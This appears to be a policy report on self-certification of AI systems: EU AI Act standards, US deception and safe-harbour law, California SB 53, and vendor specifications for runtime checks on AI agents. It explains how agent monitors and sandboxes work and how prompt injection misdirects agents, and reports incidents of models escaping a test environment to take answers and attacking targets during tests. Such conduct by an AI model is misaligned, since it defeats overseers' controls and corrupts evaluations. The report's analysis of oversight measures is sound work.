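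Self-declaring conformance under the EU AI Act carries more obligations than announcing it in a press release. Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database before selling them. Authorities can inspect company premises without warning and demand training data. Under certain conditions, they can also demand source code. Breaking the high-risk rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the authorities need enough staff to use these powers, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments will pay for the expertise.

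### The committee behind the AI standards

CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts and vote on its final drafts.

It is hard to establish who sits on the committee. Gardhouse and colleagues describe its membership as largely drawn from industry. The European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both accounts may be true, since an "independent" expert can be a consultant with corporate clients. The committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct limits what members can reveal about one another's affiliations. The *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards* call for public registers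 of interests, which would settle the question.

Outsiders have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A trade union confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, and a consumer organisation has experts in every working group. The EU gives the consumer organisation about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, not just AI. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as non-voting observers.

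Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. According to the letter opening the Ombudsman's inquiry, the group was concerned that the committee's minutes are secret and that big technology companies prevail. The Commission defended industry's central role. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee, because they would exclude every company that sells AI. That is a good argument against exclusion, but it does not justify letting members keep their employers' names private.

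The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had not acted improperly and reviews the standards' substance before approving them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

The Commission had already proposed legislation on European standardisation in October to replace the 2012 regulation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). According to EUbusiness's *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal aims to speed up the work and give smaller companies more representation. These aims may conflict, since consortia have usually gained speed by leaving people out.

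### One standard and a later deadline

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A company that follows it can presume that its internal procedures comply with the Act, but not that its product is accurate or fair enough. Similarly, the certified chemical companies had approved management systems but no required level of emissions.

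Companies can already buy certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Commission ruled that the standard could not satisfy the Act's quality management requirement, partly because the two define risk differently. ISO's management standards generally define risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. A hospital should not accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that a product complies with the Act.

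The standards were late, and legislators postponed parts of the EU AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU's member states approved in June 2026, moved the deadline for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in regulated products moved back a year, to 2 August 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026 as planned. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

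Gardhouse and colleagues report that the delay in the standards was a key factor in the postponement. When private experts can postpone a public obligation by missing their deadline, the affected companies have little reason to hurry, though nothing suggests that committee members worked slowly on purpose.

Biometrics companies have a reason to want the remaining standards quickly, because the standards will let them assess themselves instead of needing a notified body when the rules apply in December 2027. The committee will therefore reduce outside checking in one of the most sensitive uses of AI when it finishes its work.

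### An emotion-recognition system assesses well

In January 2026 three Austrian researchers published an attempt to self-certify the AI software from an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's facial expression (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*). They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, with detailed questions about six aspects of a system. They assessed only reliability and fairness because they lacked time for the other four.

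The researchers first rebuilt the original software. It chose correctly among four emotions 54 per cent of the time, roughly what a buyer would have expected from its documentation. But its average confidence in its answers was only 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent of a blind guess. The old training images came with no information about people's age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked whether the software treated groups equally.

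The researchers then added images, labelled them and redesigned the model.

| Measure | Result after improvement |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for women | 69.8% |
| Accuracy for men | 66.2% |
| Accuracy for Caucasian faces | nearly 70% |
| Accuracy for African-American faces | 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | 45.6% |

The new system was judged to satisfy the catalogue on both reliability and fairness. The catalogue's questions led directly to better data and higher accuracy, which is evidence that self-assessment can improve a product.

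The pass itself is less convincing. The system had to exceed 60 per cent accuracy, but neither the AI Act nor a harmonised standard contains that figure. The researchers called the racial gap of 7.85 percentage points acceptable. They accepted the result for people over 70 because they could not find more images and older people were not the installation's main audience. The system's confidence was also higher than its accuracy, which suggests that it had gone from giving correct answers too little confidence to giving some wrong ones too much. An assessor with no stake in the system might have made the same decisions, but would probably have had to justify them more thoroughly.

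Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment could not show conformity with the AI Act, because no harmonised standards had been published, the catalogue did not count as one, and they had not carried out the legal procedure. Emotion recognition also falls in the Act's biometric category, so a company selling this system could not use internal control until it had suitable standards to apply. The researchers were not trying to sell anything, whereas a vendor with a launch date would have more reason to set an easy threshold and less reason to publish the result for older people.

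### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital parts, from smart toys to business software. Its main obligations apply from December 2027. Self-assessment is the default, and the Commission has estimated that about 90 per cent of products will qualify for it.

The law sets stricter rules for products that protect other products. Makers of browsers, password managers and operating systems can assess their own products only if they apply harmonised standards, equivalent Commission rules or a suitable European certification scheme. Makers of firewalls need an outside assessment, whatever standard they follow. Developers of open-source software in these categories can still assess it themselves if they publish the technical documentation, which lets outsiders do some of the checking.

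Legislators thus set the level of scrutiny by a product's function, whereas most providers covered by the AI Act outside biometrics can assess themselves, even if they sell software for policing or credit scoring. A mistake in such software can harm people as seriously as a faulty firewall can. Legislators may have treated the two differently because security testing is an established business, while few outside bodies yet know how to assess AI.

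Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also arriving late. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first to 18 November, just over a year before the main obligations begin.

### When a false claim breaks American law

The United States has no general equivalent of the CE mark. It relies heavily on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. If a company advertises that it follows a voluntary standard, the claim has to be true.

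In 2025 the FTC accused Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98 per cent accuracy when independent tests had found the software 53 per cent accurate on general material. The case was straightforward because Workado had advertised a specific figure. Deception law is much weaker against vague promises, such as one Safe Harbor member's claim that it exceeded the requirements.

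The FTC's penalties are weak at first. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, although it can negotiate a payment, as it did with TRUSTe in 2014. It usually obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order.

The FTC can act against unfair practices even when a company has promised nothing. It must show that the practice causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This is hard to show for an AI product whose failures are rare or poorly recorded.

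In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC has not accused either company of deception. If it does, the case could show how strictly a developer's public statements about safety bind it.

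*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the European Commission had also questioned the same two companies about safety incidents. The Commission can rely on specific duties in the AI Act, while the FTC has to fit its case into a general law on unfair and deceptive practices.

### Safe harbours

Some American states reward companies for following a named framework. Lawyers call this a safe harbour, the term that gave the old data-transfer programme its name.

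Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence against negligence claims after a data breach. The business must have kept and followed a written security programme that reasonably conforms to one of several listed frameworks, including ISO/IEC 27000 standards and FedRAMP. PCI DSS counts only in combination with another framework. When a framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version, so private committees can revise the conditions of a legal defence without a legislative vote.

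Ohio's law sensibly requires a business to prove its conformance in court, where a signed questionnaire may not be enough, and its rule about PCI DSS reduces the danger from gaps in that standard. But if a framework misses a serious weakness, a customer whose data is stolen through that weakness may get no compensation. The EU's presumption of conformity is weaker in this respect because authorities can still act against a dangerous product that follows the standard.

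A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 offers a defence to companies that discover their own violations through internal review and substantially comply with a risk framework such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The defence could avoid a problem with the American electricity standard, under which companies risked fines for reporting faults they had found.

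Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead recommend safe harbours for people who do good-faith safety research and audits, provided auditors follow established good practice. They distrust companies "grading their own homework" and want a public-interest body to supervise the auditors. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits. Even so, their proposal fits the evidence from Gujarat better than a safe harbour that depends on a company's account of itself.

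### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a developer's own safety rules legally binding. It applies to companies that have trained AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

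This closes one gap in deception law, which let a developer avoid liability by publishing nothing. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own safety thresholds instead of setting a minimum level of safety. The developer can change its thresholds if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that promises to run ten specific tests can break the law by running nine, while a competitor that promises "appropriate testing" is much safer from prosecution. The law limits this vagueness somewhat by requiring frameworks to address a list of topics.

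The penalties are small for companies of this size. Only the state's attorney general can seek them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue. Under the AI Act, a company with a turnover of €500 million could face a fine of €15 million.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models gives developers similar freedom to choose the measures they consider "appropriate", though they are expected to justify the choice. Twenty-four companies had signed it when Gardhouse and colleagues wrote. Unlike California, the EU has an AI Office that receives the developers' frameworks and model reports and can investigate them under the AI Act.

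### Who should make the value judgements

Critics object that legislators who rely on private standards hand political decisions to industry committees. For example, measuring the emotion-recognition system's gap of 7.85 percentage points between racial groups takes technical skill, but deciding whether the gap is acceptable means judging how much worse a product may treat some people than others. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the planned accuracy standard offers metrics and methods but no threshold, so that judgement may fall to each provider rather than to the committee.

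The usual defense of private standards is that statutes cannot keep up with technical detail. Legislators drafted the AI Act before AI agents were in wide use, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that many of its provisions fit agents badly. A detailed statute might have become outdated even sooner. The card companies' council could revise PCI DSS without a parliament's approval.

The AI Act's own standards give little support to the claim that standards can be written faster than laws. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and published the reference to the first one 41 months later, while the Act itself took about 38 months from proposal to adoption. The comparison is a little unfair to the standards committee, which began while the law was still changing and had to write several standards at once. But legislators can also act quickly when they want to, since they later passed the amendments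 that postponed the Act's deadlines in only about seven months.

Technical committees should decide how to measure accuracy across groups, and public authorities should decide how large a difference the law allows. A single limit would not suit every product, since an art installation and a police system have very different consequences. A regulator could set limits for each use and revise them more easily than a parliament could. Article 41 of the AI Act already lets the Commission write common specifications if the standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the committee's finished standards fell short.

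## What the new specifications for governing AI agents require

In 2026, while the AI Act's harmonised standards were running late, software vendors published their own, narrower specifications for what a program should check before it lets an agent act. Engineers use the term "runtime governance" for comparing an agent's actions with written policy while the agent runs.

### Why agents prompted a rush of specifications

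Suppose a hospital gives an agent permission to search patient records and to send email. Conventional access control checks each permission separately, so it can confirm that the agent may send email but can't detect that the agent has just opened 3,000 patients' files and is now writing to an outside address. Microsoft's example is a login token for the chat service Slack. The token is safe when an agent uses it to post a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

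Agents also work too fast for people to approve every step. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's AARM specification, agents can make hundreds of calls to software tools in a minute, and some of the results, such as a sent email, are irreversible. Agents also read documents and web pages written by strangers, which may contain instructions meant to misdirect them, an attack known as prompt injection.

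Microsoft says that its customers had been filling these gaps themselves. Some wrote rules into the agent's instructions, which a model may fail to follow. Others built checks into the framework, the code developers use to build agents, and had to rewrite them for each framework they used. A hospital with agents on four frameworks had no single place to write a rule for all of them.

In December 2025 OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, published a list of ten risks for AI agents. Four months later, Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* cited that list and the AI Act's original deadline for high-risk systems.

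The danger became more concrete in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and took answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Vendors had already published the five main texts by then, but the incidents prompted further proposals.

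### Five texts and their owners

AARM appeared first, in February. The specification describes its author, Herman Errico, as an independent researcher, but in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*, Errico (2026) recalls coining the name "through technical product research at Vanta". Vanta donated the specification in April to the Cloud Security Alliance, which acknowledges that Vanta is a corporate member.

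In March, the chip maker Nvidia released OpenShell, software that confines agents. In September it announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with monitoring software and Nvidia chips. Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit in April and the Agent Control Specification in June. Between those two releases, staff at the security company Zenity launched a separate project, the Agent Control Standard. It has the same initials as Microsoft's specification, so contracts should use the full name.

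| Text | Author | Licence | Who controls it | Product that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AARM | Herman Errico, at Vanta | Creative Commons for the text, MIT in the code repository | A Cloud Security Alliance working group | None; vendors build their own |
| OpenShell | Nvidia | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia | Open Agent Safety Platform |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Microsoft | MIT | Microsoft | It is itself working software |
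| Agent Control Standard | Contributors coordinated by two Zenity employees | MIT | The project, which says no company owns it | None named at launch |
| Agent Control Specification | Microsoft | MIT | Microsoft | Agent Governance Toolkit |

The specifications differ in what they provide as well as in who owns them. AARM lists what a product must do and leaves the vendor to build it. The Agent Control Specification defines a file format and comes with code. OpenShell and the Agent Governance Toolkit are mainly software, so a competitor who wants to follow them has to work from the code and its documentation.

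### Eight checks and one email

The Agent Control Specification lets a company apply a policy at eight points in an agent's work. That work might be summarising a patient's visit for a nurse and emailing the summary to the nurse's colleague.

| Point | What a policy could examine |
|---|---|
| The agent starts | Its settings |
| The request arrives | The nurse's instruction |
| Before the model runs | Everything the model is about to read |
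| After the model responds | The response, before any software acts on it |
| Before a tool runs | The recipient and text of the email |
| After a tool runs | The visit notes that came back from the database |
| Before the final answer | The message the nurse will see |
| The agent shuts down | The record of the session |

Microsoft's worked example, an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the organisation, uses only the check before a tool runs. The developer writes a manifest, a short file that names the policy, the point where it applies and the tool it concerns. When the agent tries to send an email, the program running it (the host) pauses and passes on the tool's name and the recipient's address to be checked against the policy. If the address is outside the organisation, the policy returns the verdict "deny" and the host does not send the email. The other possible verdicts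 are "allow", "warn" and "escalate".

A manifest produces the same verdict in two programming environments. This portability is the specification's main attraction, because a hospital could change its agent framework and keep its rules.

But the policy in the example is crude. It would block a lunch invitation to someone at another hospital, and it would let the agent send a patient's entire file to any colleague. A better policy would depend on what the agent had already read. Microsoft's design allows this, but it runs each check separately, so a policy can take earlier actions into account only if the host includes them in the information it passes on. The specification does not require the host to include them.

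The Agent Control Standard also covers moments such as when an agent stores a memory, moves from planning to acting, or hands work to another agent. Its announced verdicts are allow, deny and modify. It extends existing formats for recording what agents do and for listing their components.

The Agent Governance Toolkit has a much wider scope. Its seven packages include a policy engine, an identity system for agents, an emergency stop and a package that maps an agent's controls to laws and standards such as HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Another package gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000 that changes with the agent's behaviour. Microsoft therefore decides, at least by default, what makes an agent more or less trustworthy.

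### AARM's nine requirements

AARM's first six requirements are compulsory for any product that claims to comply. The last three apply only to its higher level, AARM Extended.

| | Level | What the product does |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Must | Checks every action before it happens |
| R2 | Must | Remembers the user's request, earlier actions and the sensitivity of data the agent has read |
| R3 | Must | Judges each action against both written policy and the user's request |
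| R4 | Must | Can allow, deny or modify an action, ask a person to approve it, or defer it until more is known |
| R5 | Must | Signs a record of each action and decision so that later tampering is detectable |
| R6 | Must | Ties each action to the person, account, agent, session and permissions behind it |
| R7 | Should | Measures how far the agent has drifted from the request |
| R8 | Should | Sends its records to the customer's security systems |
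| R9 | Should | Gives the agent only the access that each action needs |

AARM's R2 and R3 require steps that the Agent Control Specification leaves to the developer. An AARM product has to connect the agent's search of patient records with the email that follows. If it can't determine how sensitive the records are, it must treat them as being in the hospital's most sensitive category.

R7 applies to an agent that strays from its task without outside interference. In the specification's example, a user asks for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent then takes a series of steps that each seem reasonable given the one before: it reads the client's emails, notices a mention of a competitor's prices, searches for more about the competitor, and ends up accessing confidential strategy documents.

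To measure such drift, a product can use a language model to turn the request and the action into lists of numbers, so that similar meanings produce lists that point in similar directions. The distance between request *r* and action *a* is then

d = 1 − cosine(*r*, *a*)

In a simplified example with two numbers per item, a request of (3, 4) and an action of (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, so the distance between them, 1 minus the cosine, is 0.04. An action of (4, −3) has a cosine of 0 with the same request and a distance of 1. The specification sets no limit on the distance, and each customer must find one by experiment. Two products can therefore both qualify for AARM Extended even if one stops the agent at the competitor's prices and the other lets it reach the strategy documents.

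R4 leaves a similar choice about how often to involve people. Suppose a hospital's agents take 20,000 actions a day and the policy sends 1 per cent of them to a person. At two minutes each, the 200 approvals take nearly seven hours. At 5 per cent, approvals take more than 33 hours, and tired reviewers may start approving everything. Errico lists this as an unsolved problem.

The weakest choice in the list may be making R9, which limits the agent's access, optional. The specification itself warns that even perfect checking fails if that access is too powerful. A product can be "AARM-compliant" while its agent holds an administrator's credentials for the whole hospital. A plausible innocent explanation is that requiring narrower access would have been harder for vendors, because the customer's other systems have to support it. A buyer should still ask for R9 by name.

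### Moving the checks outside the agent

A check can run inside the agent's own software, on the network between the agent and its tools, or in the operating system underneath. A check inside the software has access to the user's full request, but it depends on developers connecting every tool correctly. A check in the operating system is harder to avoid, but it detects only low-level events, such as a program opening a file, and cannot determine whether the user wanted them.

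NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes controls that sit outside the agent. Each agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted access to files and networks, and can do only what the operator has permitted. A supervisor program checks the agent's outgoing requests and can, for example, let it read a hospital's appointment calendar but not change it. The supervisor also holds the real passwords and keys, so the agent never has them.

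*OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* (Ashley, 2026) argues that companies should demand this separation from every supplier, because an agent can't override controls outside its process. The argument is sound but limited, and it doesn't depend on trusting Ashley's employer, the research firm Futurum, which works for many technology companies, including some it writes about.

OpenShell also has a "policy prover", which uses formal logic to check whether a set of permissions stays within a boundary that the operator has defined. If it does not, the prover gives a specific action that would cross the boundary. This is a stronger guarantee than testing a few cases, but it cannot establish that the operator has put the boundary in the right place.

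### The harms these texts leave out

All five specifications treat the danger mainly as an agent doing something its owner has not authorised. This definition suits companies that sell controls to agent owners. It also leaves out several things a patient might expect of a "safe" agent.

None of these specifications sets requirements for the model's dispositions, such as whether it tends to deceive people or pursue its own goals. AARM treats the model as untrustworthy. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit governs what agents do and not what they "think or say". The toolkit includes a package that enforces the developer's rules during agent training, but the package does not examine what the model has learned.

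Nobody can yet reliably verify a model's motives, so a control that works regardless of them is useful. Such a control can also stay in place when a hospital replaces one model with another.

An authorised action can still be wrong. Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit does not detect false information passed to a permitted tool. If a hospital lets an agent update medication charts and the agent enters ten times the correct dose, the action is within policy. Microsoft also claims that the toolkit addresses all ten of OWASP's agent risks, including the hijacking of an agent's goals. But it acknowledges that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, so "addressing" a risk may only mean limiting the damage.

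A conformant product may still enforce a bad policy. AARM's specification treats the process of writing policies as trusted, and Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists valid but overly permissive policies as a remaining risk. Such documents can hardly prescribe the policies themselves, since a rule that suits a hospital would make no sense for a bank. A careless hospital and a careful one can therefore run the same conformant product, and a buyer's own policy may matter more than the vendor's claim of conformance.

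People outside the organisation get the least attention. If a hospital told its billing agent to telephone patients at midnight about unpaid debts, the calls would match the request under R3 and be thoroughly recorded under R5, and none of AARM's nine requirements would stop them. The vendors may reasonably reply that debt collection is a matter for legislators, but that holds only if nobody presents conformance as evidence that an agent is safe for the public.

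### Whether a rival can use them

Anyone may copy all five texts and the code that comes with them, but their licences differ on patents. Apache 2.0 includes a patent licence from each contributor, MIT does not mention patents, and Creative Commons licences exclude patent rights. OpenShell's Apache licence therefore gives a competitor the clearest right to build on it, although Nvidia has tied OpenShell more closely to its own products than the other authors have tied their texts to theirs.

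Outsiders have begun to use the new specifications. Aviatrix, a network company, offers an add-on that applies the controls at network level, the *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification*. Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents run inside OpenShell without changes, according to Ashley. Microsoft's *Changelog*, part of the toolkit's documentation, lists guides for running it on Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as Microsoft's own. These are signs of openness, since Microsoft could have supported only its own cloud.

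Nvidia's hardware is a clearer case of dependence. Gibson (2026), in *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar*, explains that developers can extend OpenShell to Arm and Intel chips, but that Sentry runs on Nvidia's BlueField-4. Sentry monitors agents from outside and can stop them within milliseconds. Putting the monitor on separate hardware is sensible because a compromised computer cannot easily interfere with it. However, if buyers required this design in their contracts, they would have only one supplier. They could instead specify how quickly and independently the monitor must act, and let any chip maker meet the target.

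Ashley suggests that if companies make OpenShell their standard environment for agents, Nvidia will control the boundary around its competitors' models as well as its own.

The licences are more open than the process for making changes. Microsoft welcomes proposals for the Agent Control Specification but decides what the text says. It also says that wherever its code departs from the text, the code is wrong, which helps rivals who build from the text. In April Microsoft hoped to move the toolkit to a foundation. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an undated consultancy review, says that this had not happened and that one person had done most of the work. The toolkit was still in preview, and version 4 had merged 45 software packages into five. Such a young project is unlikely to have locked anyone in yet, though early users have to keep up with changes they did not choose.

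The Agent Control Standard's launch announcement says that no single company "owns, controls or commercially gates" it. Both named coordinators worked for Zenity, which sells security for agents, and one of them co-founded it. Zenity's commercial interest does not make the text wrong, but the claim of neutrality will be more credible when people from competing companies can outvote the coordinators.

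AARM has gone furthest in sharing control. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* lists four co-chairs, including Errico and Chris Hughes, who founded Resilient Cyber, the newsletter that argued the industry lacked a definition of this kind. Cloud Security Alliance's *Technical Working Group* says that all changes and conformance decisions happen in the open. A hospital can therefore follow the debate, but a group made up mostly of vendors could still decide in vendors' favor.

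Vanta, which employs AARM's author, may gain customers from AARM even after giving it away. A company that wants official recognition for its product must also hold a security certification such as SOC 2. This requirement is easy to defend on security grounds, but Vanta's main business is helping companies obtain such certifications.

### Definitions that may outlast their authors

Errico is open about the value of naming a product category. Vanta had already named two others, and Errico compares AARM to a category of security software. The research firm Gartner named that category in 2005, and a whole market then organised around it. By the end of April, 42 companies had joined AARM's list of builders. They have begun to describe their products in AARM's terms, whether or not they ever meet all nine requirements.

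The Cloud Security Alliance can spread AARM's terms further, because its *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* matches AARM's components to the Alliance's existing list of AI controls. A hospital that asks suppliers to follow that list could adopt AARM's view of agent safety without considering any other.

AARM claims to specify what a product must do and leave open how, the form that Carnahan and Phelps recommend, but it only partly succeeds. Errico rules out any policy that judges an action without considering the user's intent, and that requirement prescribes a method as much as a result. Forrester's *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes products that instead place an agent inside a process a person has written in advance, with fixed limits and approval steps. An agent that can only match an invoice to an order and pay it once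 may not need a check on the user's intent. If the working group refused a product of this kind even though it protected customers equally well, that would be good evidence of lock-in. The group could reconsider the requirement in the planned second version.

The freedom that AARM gives vendors also makes it harder for their customers to switch products. AARM doesn't require a particular policy language or define a common format for messages between products, so a hospital that replaced one AARM product with another could have to rewrite every rule. The Agent Control Specification solves this problem with a portable manifest, but Microsoft can change the manifest's format. The licences allow the two specifications to be combined, which would give a buyer AARM's requirements and Microsoft's portability. Someone would first have to reconcile their verdicts, since Microsoft's specification has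 no equivalent of "defer" and AARM has no equivalent of "warn".

AARM could help most with agents that run entirely on a supplier's computers, such as ChatGPT. The customer controls neither the code nor the network, so the supplier has to provide a way to check each action before it happens. Errico observes that suppliers have little reason to do this until customers demand it, and that customers can't easily demand it without a standard to point to. This is the best argument for publishing a standard early, even if the first draft serves its author's interests.

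### The Linux Foundation and NIST

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. It began with three contributions: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools; OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents; and Goose, an agent from the payments company Block. These mostly concern how agents work and connect, and don't limit what agents may do. But several of the control texts rely on the Model Context Protocol to check an agent's requests, so the protocol's design affects what those checks can cover.

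In August 2026 the Linux Foundation also took on TRACE, a format for proving what happened while an agent ran. Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026) reports that the security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. A TRACE record identifies the model that ran, its environment, the kind of data involved and the rules that applied, and the computer's hardware authenticates the record. An auditor could use it to discover that a hospital had switched off a control the day after its annual audit, but not to determine whether the control was effective.

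Chip makers including AMD and Intel helped write TRACE, and they would benefit from demand for secure hardware. But AMD and Intel compete with each other, and the format combines six existing standards, so it is less likely than Sentry to tie a buyer to one supplier. TRACE's software had almost 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the total is weak evidence of how many companies use it.

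The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect reports of incidents and near misses. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting for the Open Secure AI Alliance, and the Linux Foundation published the draft for comment in August. Members would report in confidence, and the alliance would warn those affected and look for recurring failures.

This could provide evidence that the other texts lack. If SAFE found that most incidents involved agents with too much access, AARM's working group would have a strong reason to make R9 compulsory. Confidentiality should encourage companies to report, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the alliance's conclusions. The alliance had more than 120 members when SiliconANGLE reported on the proposal, but they did not include Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, two of which had just disclosed the incidents that supported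 the case for it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST does not regulate companies, and its approach leaves vendors to write most of the first drafts of standards. Microsoft's documentation already lists a response to NIST's request for information about agent security.

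NIST could add what vendors have little reason to supply, such as a common set of tests or a requirement to consider people outside the organisation. Its choices may also affect the outcome of court cases under safe-harbour laws such as the one in Texas, for example if a future NIST framework for agents adopted a vendor's definition.

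## How AI agent products are declared conformant

A hospital choosing software to supervise its AI agents can read AARM's requirements for free, but it usually relies on someone else to check whether a product meets them. AARM keeps a public registry of companies for this purpose, with two labels that provide very different levels of assurance.

A company gets the label "Aligned" by submitting an entry through the code-sharing site GitHub. AARM's *Builder Registry* requires no conformance testing for this label. According to Errico, who wrote the specification, the label means that a company is working on the problem and its product deals with at least one part of it. An Aligned product may therefore fail most of AARM's nine requirements.

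The label "Conformant" is meant for buyers. To earn it, a product must meet six compulsory requirements, or all nine for the higher level, and AARM's working group reviews the evidence. On 30 April 2026 the registry listed 42 companies, of which only Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal were Conformant. By June it listed 57 Aligned companies, while AARM's *The system category for agentic runtime security* listed five Conformant products. Airia, then still listed as Aligned, announced its own conformance in August and put the worldwide total at fewer than ten.

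The low number suggests that the working group does not approve every applicant. But AARM has not published how many companies applied and failed, and most of the Aligned companies may never have applied.

People also confuse the two labels. Assury's registry entry advertised "AARM-conformant policy enforcement" when the company was only Aligned. Claw Times, a news site, reported that AARM had 40 "conformant and aligned" companies, then called them "40 conformant companies" a few paragraphs later, while Errico counted three conformant companies at about the same time.

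### An hour with an AI interviewer

When AARM launched in February 2026, Errico spent up to half a day on a call with each vendor that applied, going through the requirements and asking for evidence, and then wrote up the findings. As the queue grew, an AI interviewer took over. Vendors connect to it from an AI assistant such as Claude, and the interview lasts about an hour.

If the vendor claims to have a protection, the interviewer asks which policy provides it, on which system, and who is responsible. Every "yes" needs a screenshot or document, and the server rejects vague evidence. If the vendor has nothing to show, the interviewer says the answer should be "no" and asks the vendor to describe the gap.

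AARM's *Conformance Requirements* sets out the rest of the procedure. An applicant must complete a testing protocol, take part in the working group's community and run its product with real agents in production. It then submits its evidence and waits up to 14 days for a report. Members of the working group make the final decision.

AARM's review is more demanding than the questionnaire for a Level 1 listing in the STAR registry. Its main weakness is the evidence it accepts. The server can reject vague answers, but it cannot verify that detailed ones are true. A screenshot of a rule against emailing outsiders shows that somebody wrote the rule, but not that the product stops the email. An applicant could also stage the screenshot or take it from a version that no customer uses.

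### Whether anyone tests the product

The Cloud Security Alliance's full specification sets out a test for each AARM requirement. To check that a product can stop an action before it happens, the tester writes a policy that forbids an action, submits that action, and confirms that it had no effect and that the product recorded the refusal. To check that an agent gets only the access it needs, the tester requests permission to read a file and confirms that the same credentials cannot change it.

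The applicant runs these tests and submits the results. AARM's published procedure includes no step in which anyone outside the company operates the product. In ISO/IEC terms, the evidence is first-party, and only the review and the decision come from outside.

Suppliers can run their own tests and still let outsiders check the results. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online login, certifies software against FAPI, a set of security rules for sensitive data such as bank records. Its *Submission of Results for FAPI RPs* requires developers to pass every test before they apply. The foundation then publishes their full log files, where a competitor can look for suspected mistakes. AARM's working group says that it makes conformance decisions publicly, but the registry shows little more than each company's status and a short description. A hospital would learn much more from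 the list of gaps that the interviewer recorded.

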